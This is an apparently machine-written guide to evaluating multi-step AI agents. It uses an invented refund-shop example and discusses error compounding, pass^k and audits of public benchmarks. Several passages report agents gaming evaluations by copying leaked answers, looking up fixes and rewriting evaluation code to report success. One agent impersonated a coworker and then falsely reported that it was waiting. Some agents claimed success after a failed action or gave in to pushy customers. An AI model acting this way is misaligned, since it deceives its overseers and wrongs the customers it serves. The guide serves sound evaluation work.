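# Building an in-house evaluation for multi-step AI agents: varying runs, failure types and the relevance of public benchmarks

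## What an agent evaluation consists of and how companies evaluate agents now

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it. The model works towards a goal by calling tools over many steps. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database query or a payment request. In an agent evaluation, a company gives the agent a set of jobs under controlled conditions and scores the results. The evaluation should show how often the agent does the company's own work properly and why it fails.

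Both questions matter more now that agents change records as well as read them. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* (May and June 2026) found that 90% of teams using agents let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier, though most of these teams require a person's approval. Customer service was the most common main use in *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey of 1,340 people by LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents.

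### One trial of a refund agent

An invented online shop, used here as an example, has an agent that handles refund requests by chat. The agent can look up customers and orders, read the refund policy, issue refunds, pass a case to an employee and close a support ticket. The shop's engineers test it on 50 tasks, or test cases, each with a fixed starting state, an instruction and a success criterion. In one task, the starting state is a copy of the shop's database containing an open ticket and an order for a jacket that arrived twelve days ago. The jacket's list price was $80, but the customer paid $64 with a voucher. The instruction is to handle the customer's request according to the policy, which grants a refund of the amount paid if goods turn out to be faulty within 30 days. The agent succeeds if the database ends up with a single refund of $64 on that order, a closed ticket and no other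 change.

A trial is one attempt at one task. A program called the evaluation harness starts each trial by loading a fresh copy of the database and connecting the agent to test versions of its tools. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer from a short brief: the zip broke, you want your money back, and you do not have the order number to hand.

The simulated user's first message goes to the scaffold, which is the software around the agent's model. The scaffold combines the message with the agent's standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it all to the model. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. As this loop repeats in a good trial, the agent asks for the customer's email address, searches for the order, reads the policy, checks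 the amount paid, refunds $64, messages the customer and closes the ticket.

During each trial, the harness records the trajectory, which is the complete sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that tells the user the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the refund agent could promise the money after the payment tool has returned an error.

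A grader, which can be code, a model or a person, then scores the outcome or the trajectory. For the jacket, a few lines of code can check for the $64 refund, while an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) can read the conversation and assess whether the agent explained its decision clearly. A full pass is one trial of every task, or 50 trials for the shop.

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. On *AlphaEval*, a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 inside one commercial coding product and 53.45 inside another (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A company that tests a bare model and then deploys it inside its own scaffold has therefore tested a different system from the one its customers use.

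### Why older kinds of test fall short

Testing a single model answer takes a prompt, a response and a grading rule, and the main failure to look for is a wrong answer. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that an agent can also pick the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction, expose private data, break a business policy or act outside its permitted scope. A refund agent might describe the policy correctly and then refund the wrong order, and a grader that checks only the text would pass the agent.

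Engineers have long known how to test ordinary software that acts on databases. Given the same input and state, a conventional refund program nearly always does the same thing. A language model's output usually varies under those conditions, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it later even though nothing has changed.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, identify three further differences. First, when a payment request times out, conventional software can safely resend it with the same identifying key, and the payment service discards the duplicate. An agent's model writes the request anew, perhaps in a different form, so the key may not match and the customer may receive two refunds. Second, an integrity check can confirm that a note in an agent's memory is undamaged, but not that it is true. Third, restoring the agent to an earlier state does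 not bring back money the shop has already paid out.

### How errors compound, and when they do not

Length makes all this worse. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, if steps are independent of one another, and if any error is final, then it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. For 20 steps at 98% each:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An agent that looks nearly faultless at each step would thus fail a third of its tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length. With per-step accuracy *p*, success falls to a chosen rate *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 98% accuracy per step, success drops to one half after about 34 steps, and at 99%, after about 69. Small gains in step accuracy therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks at the same success rate. A 95% success rate on 20-step tasks would require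 99.7% accuracy per step.

Real agents meet neither condition. They recover from many of their errors. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested different scaffolds on 300 tasks, found that agents recovered from 89.8% of the tool errors labelled in its general sample, and that 403 of 1,400 runs with full marks contained an error. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise report that some coding agents working in a computer terminal corrected even a serious error and went on to complete the task.

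Recovery changes the arithmetic a good deal. Suppose the refund agent repairs half of its errors before they do harm. Its rate of fatal errors falls from 2% to 1% per step, and success over 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%. If it repairs nine in ten, success reaches 96%. (These rates are invented, and the sum still assumes independent steps.)

Errors that agents don't correct tend to persist. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools. In 48.6% of failed trajectories, the largest group, the agent kept calling tools intensively after an error without recovering. In another 26.7%,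 it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the median decisive error came at step 7, the run could no longer be saved by about step 12, and visible evidence of failure appeared only around step 16.

An agent's own mistakes can also lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and add them to a running total, then varied how many wrong totals appeared in the conversation history. Models made mistakes more often when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, so the problem is probably smaller for agents built with current models than it was for agents in 2025.

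Researchers still disagree about whether success falls faster or slower than the simple formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks of four lengths. Mean success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on the longest. For most models, the drop from short to medium tasks was steeper than it would be if errors were independent and equally likely at every step. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their errors, but the longer tasks may simply have been harder at every step.

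The same difficulty affects the opposite view. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, and hence a half-life. In 2026 he concluded that the risk more likely declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a curve drawn across many tasks cannot show whether the risk declines within each task or the tasks simply vary in difficulty. If most of the failures occur early, on hard tasks, the remaining runs are mostly on easier ones, so the risk appears to decline even though it has not declined within any single task. On either view, a company cannot calculate its agent's success rate from the accuracy of single steps, so it has to run whole tasks, several times each.

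Two measures summarise such repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed, both averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds at a single task 75% of the time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³ ≈ 42%. Estimating either measure from a handful of trials takes a little more care. Pass@k suits work in which one good attempt is enough, such as code that a programmer can try out and discard. Pass^k suits the shop better, because its agent has to get each refund right the first time. If three customers arrive with the same broken zip, pass^3 is the chance that all of them get the right treatment. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers.

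### What companies do at present

Few companies evaluate their agents on a set of tasks like the shop's 50. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. They also ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems at one of those two stages. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams worked without a benchmark set, which the paper defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five built their own sets. One started from scratch with experts labelling the right answers, and four used material they already had, such as logs, support tickets and existing test cases.

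Every question in the survey was optional, and 31 respondents answered the one about checking methods, fewer than the figure of 86 suggests. They could choose more than one method, and 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. With only 31 answers, the 95% confidence interval for human checking runs from roughly 57% to 86%. The paper's abstract states that 74% of teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but a question that allowed several answers can hardly establish that.

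Human checking also covers two different activities. In some teams, experts help write test cases and judge the agent's answers during development. In others, a person approves each action in live use, as when engineers carry out the repairs an agent recommends. An employee who must approve each refund protects the shop from bad refunds, but the shop won't know how often its agent is wrong unless someone records and counts the rejections. The interviewed teams that used LLM judges always combined them with human review, typically by sending low-confidence cases to experts and having people check a sample of the rest.

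The teams gave practical reasons for the lack of test sets. In regulated fields there is little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One supplier of voice agents works with different proprietary tools and localised dialogue for every client, so no single test set would fit them all. Feedback can also arrive very late. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of mistakes through financial losses or delays to patients. Coding agents are the exception, because compilers and test suites give immediate feedback. Many teams keep runs short to limit how far errors accumulate. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the simple formula gives a success rate of 82% for ten steps, compared with 67% for twenty.

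Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, largely in the Americas and through their own professional networks, and they offer it as qualitative evidence rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Later and larger surveys agree on human checking but differ on test sets. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents the survey that Notion took part in, in which 61% of respondents used manual review or "vibe checks" (trying the system out informally), 41% used LLM judges, 27% had fixed test sets and 11% had no formal process. LangChain found that a much higher share, 52.4%, ran tests on test sets before deployment. The gap may arise partly because LangChain sells evaluation software, which affects who answers its survey, and partly because of the wording, since respondents could count a dozen saved prompts as a test set. Lu and colleagues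 used the strictest definition and found the lowest share. Of the 27 AI product companies they surveyed around the turn of 2026, three had structured test sets with an automated pipeline, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task.

### The decisions an evaluation has to support

The first is release, where the shop must decide whether the agent may talk to customers at all, and later whether it may issue refunds without approval. To decide, the shop needs the agent's success rate on its own kinds of request and some idea of how much harm the agent's failures would do. Passing tests doesn't guarantee that the agent will work for customers. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 self-selected readers and panel members of the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among those whose organisations test before deployment,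 61% had seen a feature pass and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

When the provider releases a new model, the shop can find out whether its agent would do better with it by running both versions on the same tasks and telling a real difference from the ordinary variation between trials. Newer models do not always help. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed keeps old models running because new ones break its workflows. Of the 27 companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, 63% had low confidence that a changed model or prompt was an improvement.

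Diagnosing an agent's failures requires its trajectories, because different faults can produce the same score. Suppose the refund agent fails 12 of its 50 tasks (again an invented figure). It may have refunded the list price instead of the amount paid, or promised the money even though the payment tool had timed out. Either way it scores 38 out of 50, but the first fault calls for clearer instructions about vouchers and the second for a scaffold that checks whether a payment went through.

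## Checking whether a public benchmark predicts performance on a particular task

Writing tasks and building a test environment takes time and money, so the shop might hope to use an existing test instead. One public benchmark, τ-bench (tau-bench), looks much like the test it needs. The company Sierra developed it to measure how reliably agents handle customer service. A simulated user chats with the agent, which looks things up in a database, changes records and has to follow a written policy. In the airline version, customers want to change bookings, cancel flights or get compensation. The shop wants to know whether a model that does well on these tasks will also do well with refunds.

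### From a score to a decision

The shop must make two inferences to get from the published score to its own decision. It must first infer the agent's ability at airline bookings from its score. This depends on internal validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability under test. The shop then has to predict from that ability how the agent will handle faulty jackets, which depends on external validity, or how well a measured ability carries over to the setting where the agent will work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, took both terms from the theory of experiments. They read hundreds of trajectories from well-known benchmarks, along with reports by organisations that test AI systems, to see where each inference goes wrong.

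Benchmark scores can overstate ability. Web-browsing agents researching factual questions found the benchmark's dataset on a public site and copied the answers. Coding agents looked up a repository's later history, which contained the fix they were supposed to write, and some agents rewrote the evaluation code to report success. Scores can also be too low. A scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and too narrow a tolerance for numerical answers in CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In one cybersecurity test, agents' scores improved by 10% after researchers installed missing software packages.

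Even a sound benchmark score may not predict performance at a particular company, which may use a different scaffold, serve different kinds of customer, allow the agent more or less time, or care about qualities the benchmark doesn't measure. Whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token limit (a cap on how much text the model may process) that stops an agent early. If the score is supposed to describe the agent's general ability, the limit damages internal validity. If it is supposed to describe the agent's performance under that limit, the measurement is sound but may not apply to a company that sets a higher limit.

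A pass rate also doesn't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. Some agents in the trajectories refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and those trials score zero, the same as trials in which the agent made no progress but did no harm.

### The τ-bench Airline audits

Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-bench Airline, using trajectories from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run in a simple scaffold from Sierra. They first looked for suspicious tasks, which were those that agents passed less than 5% of the time and those on which the more capable models did relatively worse. They used two LLM judges to assess whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, based on the trajectories, the policy and the answer key. They then checked every task by hand.

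They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. In eight, the simulated user had ambiguous instructions. One was told to cancel a reservation, but not which one. The remaining eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. For example, a tool for upgrading cabins changed only the price, and a customer's date of birth in the answer key differed from the one a tool returned.

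Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5 (success in all five trials) from 20.8% to 40.0%. Half of the tasks were faulty, so the average on those must have been about 1.6%. Hardly any agent, however good, could pass them reliably.

The corrected figure may be too high. The search started from tasks that agents failed, and the judges were told to set aside any successful run. The search would therefore have missed tasks that reward a wrong action, and removing those tasks would lower the scores again.

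Kirgis and colleagues finished their audit before discovering that a team at Amazon, Cuadron and colleagues, had audited the same benchmark in 2025. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. The two teams agree about 41 of the 50 tasks, whereas two auditors who each flagged half the tasks at random would agree about roughly 25. There is little doubt that the benchmark has serious faults, though the teams disagree about the other nine tasks. Two language models flagged more tasks than either team, with 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They missed few of the 25 that people had confirmed, but about a third of their flags were false alarms. A company could use such a model to draw up a shortlist and then check it by hand.

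Repairing the tasks improves internal validity but doesn't show how the agents would treat real customers. On 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated user is told to press the agent to break the policy. An LLM judge counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Their scores can match because pass^5 counts all failures alike, including those that cost the airline money. The ratio rests on 13 tasks and a judge's labels, and both models are old by now, so the shop should measure how often each of its own candidates gives in rather than expect the same figure.

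The mix of customers also affects how well the benchmark predicts performance. Suppose an agent handles 90% of ordinary requests properly and 40% of those where the customer keeps pushing (invented figures). It would score 64% on the 25 sound tasks, where 13 customers push. If only one in twenty of the shop's customers keeps pushing, the same agent would score 87.5% on the shop's requests, so the benchmark would understate its performance there. The shop's figure would fall if customers learned that persistence works and more of them began to push.

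### Work that passes the tests and still gets rejected

Benchmarks usually grade what a program can check, and professionals may require more. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this difference for programming in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The benchmark it studied, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that users or developers had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a problem's description and the project's code, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. In the real project, a maintainer would also have to accept the change.

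METR asked four active maintainers from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests had rejected good work, and found that they had on only one of 27 problems. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They could not run the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them that the code had passed tests. It also asked them not to object if a change lacked new tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

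Reviewers disagree, and a strict one would reject some good human work too. METR therefore mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. This time, the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50% of the human baseline.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were for bad style, but maintainers also found changes that broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem.

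The result is strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean an agent "resolves 60% of real problems", but weaker evidence about what agents could do. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to the review, whereas a human contributor normally would, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but that estimate is barely distinguishable from zero and depends on which models are included.

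The shop's own check misses similar failures. It confirms only that the agent refunded $64 and closed the ticket, so it would pass an agent that did both but told the customer that the broken zip was her fault.

### How far people still trust SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) questions the benchmark's tasks, which METR had taken as they were. OpenAI created the "Verified" set in 2024 by having experts screen 1,699 earlier problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six people reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case, the hidden tests load a function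 called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard quarter of the benchmark, so it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500.

OpenAI also checked for leaked answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Some leakage is to be expected because the benchmark's material comes from public code that many developers use for training.

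Later scores support the same conclusion. In April 2026 a co-creator of SWE-bench, writing on the forum Hacker News as ofirpress, put the best score at 93.9% and called the benchmark saturated. That score leaves only about 30 problems unsolved, so the leading model must have solved at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Perhaps it reproduced memorized answers or guessed what the hidden tests required. Either way, the highest scores no longer measure skill at fixing bugs.

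When OpenAI dropped the benchmark, it recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, but it has since withdrawn that advice. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review backed by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. This time some of the faults helped the agents, because the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass.

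Others have kept SWE-bench Verified in limited use. The research group Epoch AI still lists results for it under the label "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that agents cannot look up the fix. The co-creator argued that models well below 93.9% still have room to improve, and that seems a fair measure of how far the scores can still be trusted. The difference between 40% and 80% probably reflects a real difference in programming ability, while the gap between 88% and 92% may reflect only what each model saw in training.

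### One model in two scaffolds

The best current illustration of how much a scaffold can affect a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The results list of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

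The adapted setup handles memory differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

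Scaffold and model settings also interact. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of GPT-6.2's predecessor at six levels of reasoning effort. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup but never fell below 96.7% on the adapted one. A company that had tested only the standard setup would have concluded that it needed to pay for the highest effort, even though almost any level would have been enough in the adapted setup.

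A change of scaffold can even change which model appears to be ahead. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 list and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI claimed that its model was better, citing its own result of 38.3% (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). That result came from the public games, on which OpenAI's model had scored higher than on the official list even with the official software, so the 38.3% and 30.2% scores are not really comparable.

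ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it gives every provider's model the same plain interface. OpenAI replies that evaluations should use the settings customers use. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The shop still needs to know how the model performs in the shop's own scaffold, which no public list can show.

A perfect score on puzzles also doesn't guarantee that people will like working with a model. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. This is one writer's reading of other people's reactions, but misjudged requests would matter to a shop.

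### Tasks that come from companies

A benchmark might predict better if its tasks came from real businesses. Lu and colleagues tried to achieve this for their benchmark, AlphaEval, in four stages. They found partner companies that use agents in their main business, identified what each company required, turned the requirements into tasks that a program could run and score, and revised the tasks over several rounds of validation. They deliberately kept difficulties that other benchmarks remove, such as vague instructions and information scattered over several documents. Experts in each field helped set the criteria.

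Scores varied widely by type of work, from 62.0 out of 100 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Even when all the tasks come from companies, a single average would mislead most of the companies that relied on it. Lu and colleagues also cite an analysis of 43 benchmarks and 72,342 tasks, which found that agent development centres on programming rather than the occupations where most people work. A company whose agent handles retail customer service can at least consult a public benchmark of a similar type, but one whose agent screens job applicants will have less relevant evidence.

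Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) sought realism in *SaaS-Bench* by installing 23 open-source business applications and filling them with plausible data. They wrote 106 tasks in six fields, nearly all of which require more than one application. An agent earns a checkpoint score for partial progress and a resolved score only if it gets everything right. The results depend heavily on which score is used. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best checkpoint score, 43.9%, but fully completed only four tasks (3.8%). GPT-5.4 also completed four, with a checkpoint score of 37.0%. Newer models may well do better. If a half-finished refund is of no use to the shop, the resolved score is the more relevant one.

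### Comparing the benchmark with the shop's own task

Before spending anything on test runs, the shop can compare a benchmark's tasks with the requests its customers will make. The refund agent's details in this table are invented.

| | Refund agent | τ-bench Airline | SWE-bench Verified | SaaS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order database, payments, tickets | Airline database | Code editor and command line | Web browser |
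| Length | One chat, about six tool calls | One chat with several turns | Investigation and repair of a code project | Over 100 steps on average |
| Users | Customers, a few of them pushy | Simulated customers, some of them pushy | None during the task | None during the task |
| Cost of errors | Money lost, customers wronged | All failures count the same | All failures count the same | Partial credit for progress |
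| Grading | State of the shop's records | Actions compared with an answer key | Hidden tests | Weighted checks of records, documents and open-ended answers |

τ-bench is clearly the nearest. The differences that remain are worth writing down, because each is a reason why the score might not carry over: an airline's rules on cancellation are not a shop's rules on faulty goods, and the airline benchmark charges nothing extra for a refund to the wrong person. A benchmark that differs in most rows, as SWE-bench Verified does, can give the shop at most a general impression of a model.

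Next, someone at the shop should read trajectories, which several benchmarks publish, including SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Twenty tasks are enough to reveal widespread faults. If 16% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, a random sample of twenty has about a 97% chance of including at least one faulty task, and a sample of ten has about an 83% chance. The reader needs the policy and the answer key to recognise the fault. They should read successful trials as carefully as failed ones, because leaked answers and lenient tests show up only in the successful ones.

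If the benchmark survives this, the shop can test its predictions directly. It takes several candidate models, puts each in its own scaffold, and runs them on the benchmark and on a few dozen tasks of its own. It then ranks the candidates on each and compares the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement in one number:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of candidates and *d* is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0.

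Suppose the two rankings of six candidates agree except that the first and second are swapped, as are the third and fourth. Four candidates are each off by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Of the 720 possible orders, 12 agree with the benchmark at least this well and another 12 are at least as close to its reverse. A correlation this strong, in either direction, would therefore occur by chance 3.3% of the time, which is significant at the usual 5% level. If the fifth and sixth candidates were swapped as well, ρ would drop to 0.83 and the probability would rise to 5.8%.

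With six candidates, the two rankings must agree almost perfectly before the shop can rule out luck. With four, even identical rankings would not be enough. With ten, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough, but few companies will want to set up ten models for this check. Even a correlation that passes the test is imprecise. If six candidates give a correlation of 0.89, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.99.

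Shi and colleagues published checkpoint scores in all six fields for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, GPT-5.5 and 5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The software field can stand in for a public benchmark, and each other field for a company's private work. The models' rankings in software correlate with their rankings in healthcare administration at 0.94, in business operations and media at 0.77, in team collaboration at 0.60, and in the agricultural supply chain at −0.49. Only the healthcare result passes the threshold, even though all six models ran in the same benchmark and scaffold, with the same kind of grading. The negative correlation may be partly noise, since agriculture has few tasks and the six models' scores there are within 12 points of one another.

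Noise of this kind will affect the shop's own results too. An agent that succeeds three times in four will usually score between about 62% and 88% on 40 tasks tried once each. Models of similar quality will then swap ranks by chance, and a good benchmark may look useless. Including one or two obviously weak models causes the opposite error, because they come last on both lists and raise the correlation without helping the shop choose between the three good models it is considering.

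Agreement in rank also wouldn't show how well the models perform on the task. METR's maintainers and the hidden tests could have ranked the five models in the same order and still differed by 24 points. A high correlation justifies using the benchmark to choose which models to try, but it doesn't justify releasing one.

### What public benchmarks are good for

The main argument for using public scores is that there are so many models to choose from. ARC Prize added 38 entries to its results between June and November 2026, and running that many models five times on each of 50 tasks would take the shop 9,500 trials. It makes more sense for the shop to rule out models that are far behind on the most similar public benchmark, then run its trials on five or six of the rest. It should keep models that are only a few points behind, because they may do better in its scaffold or cost much less. Despite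 its findings, METR does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

The shop can also copy the design of public benchmarks such as τ-bench, keeping the simulated customer, written policy and database but replacing flight bookings with jacket orders. It can check its new tasks for the faults that the two audits found. It can also borrow METR's idea of mixing past cases handled by employees into a blind review, to learn how often its reviewers would reject their colleagues' work.

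A known benchmark can also test the evaluation harness. If the shop gets a much lower score than a published result for the same tasks, model and scaffold, something is probably wrong with its setup. OpenAI found that reasoning was being discarded in ARC-AGI-3 because a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could barely play simple games. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified problems that do not run reliably on its machines, and calculated from another group's published results that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Scores rose significantly, however, when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. The shop should choose a benchmark that uses the same parts of the harness as its own tasks, because a programming benchmark could run without errors even if the simulated customer was receiving the wrong brief.

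## Writing tasks and building a repeatable test environment

The shop's engineers probably try a few refunds by hand before each release, and those checks are the easiest to turn into written tasks. Anthropic advises companies to start there and then go through the bug tracker and the support queue, beginning with the failures that hurt users most. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures enough at first, because most changes to an agent early in development have large effects, which show up even in a small set. The engineers will notice if a clearer instruction about vouchers fixes ten of the shop's 50 tasks, but if it fixes only one, they will need more tasks or trials to tell the improvement from luck. Teams that wait until they have hundreds of tasks start late, and then have to work out from a running system what it was supposed to do.

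A set of only past failures is harder than the shop's daily work, so its pass rate will understate how well the agent serves ordinary customers. The shop could take half its tasks from known failures and half at random from recent tickets, and report the two pass rates separately. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how the choice of tasks can unintentionally shift a result. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. When it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time for this length since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

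A language model can help write the tasks. For SaaS-Bench, Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft each task, first as a template and then with actual records and logins filled in. Human experts looked for ambiguities and for steps that nobody could carry out or check, then accepted the draft, rejected it or sent it back. Experts then carried out the tasks themselves to check whether the grader scored them correctly. The shop's reviewers should be the employees who handle refunds, because they know which exceptions to the policy the shop makes in practice.

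### A refund task and its opposite

The left column below shows the full jacket task, and the right column shows a second task, in which the agent should refuse. All the details are invented.

| | Refund due | Refund not due |
|---|---|---|
| Date during the trial | 10 June | 10 June |
| Starting database | Jacket, list price $80, $64 paid with a voucher, delivered 29 May; one open ticket; no refunds | The same, but delivered 30 April |
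| Customer's brief | The zip broke and you want your money back. Give your email address if asked. You do not have the order number. If refused, object once, then accept. | The same |
| Policy | Refund the amount paid if the customer reports a fault within 30 days of delivery. Otherwise refuse and give the reason. | The same |
| Success criterion | One refund of $64 on this order; ticket closed as "refunded"; no other change | No refund; ticket closed as "refused: too late"; no other change |
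| Reference solution | Find the customer and order, read the policy, check the payment, refund $64, message the customer, close the ticket | Find the customer and order, read the policy, message the customer with the reason, close the ticket |

The two tasks differ only in the delivery date, so the agent has to look up the order to tell them apart. An agent that refunds everyone passes the first and fails the second. Anthropic learned to test both cases where the model should act and cases where it should not when it built a web search evaluation for its chat product. Testing only whether the model searched when it should could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory.

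If the refusal task only required that no refund exist, an agent that never replied would pass. Checking the closing reason on the ticket prevents this. τ-bench once had a similar flaw and counted empty responses as successes, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an attempt passes. An earlier version of the shop's policy said only "within 30 days", so one employee might count from the purchase and another from the delivery. The agent also has to be able to find out everything the grader checks. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done in a computer terminal, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. The shop would make the same mistake if its grader required the reason "refused: too late" but the ticket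 tool did not list the permitted reasons.

The reference solution should be a short program that makes the right tool calls in the harness without a model. If the grader rejects it, something is wrong with the task, the tools or the grader. A few wrong solutions, such as refunding $80, refunding $64 twice and doing nothing, are also worth writing to check that the grader rejects them all.

### What the harness does in each trial

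The harness first creates a clean environment, which requires copies of the shop's order database, payment service and ticket system. Shi and colleagues packaged each of their 23 business applications in a container, an isolated compartment with its own software and files. They fixed the versions, settings and starting data, and reset the applications to the same state before every task.

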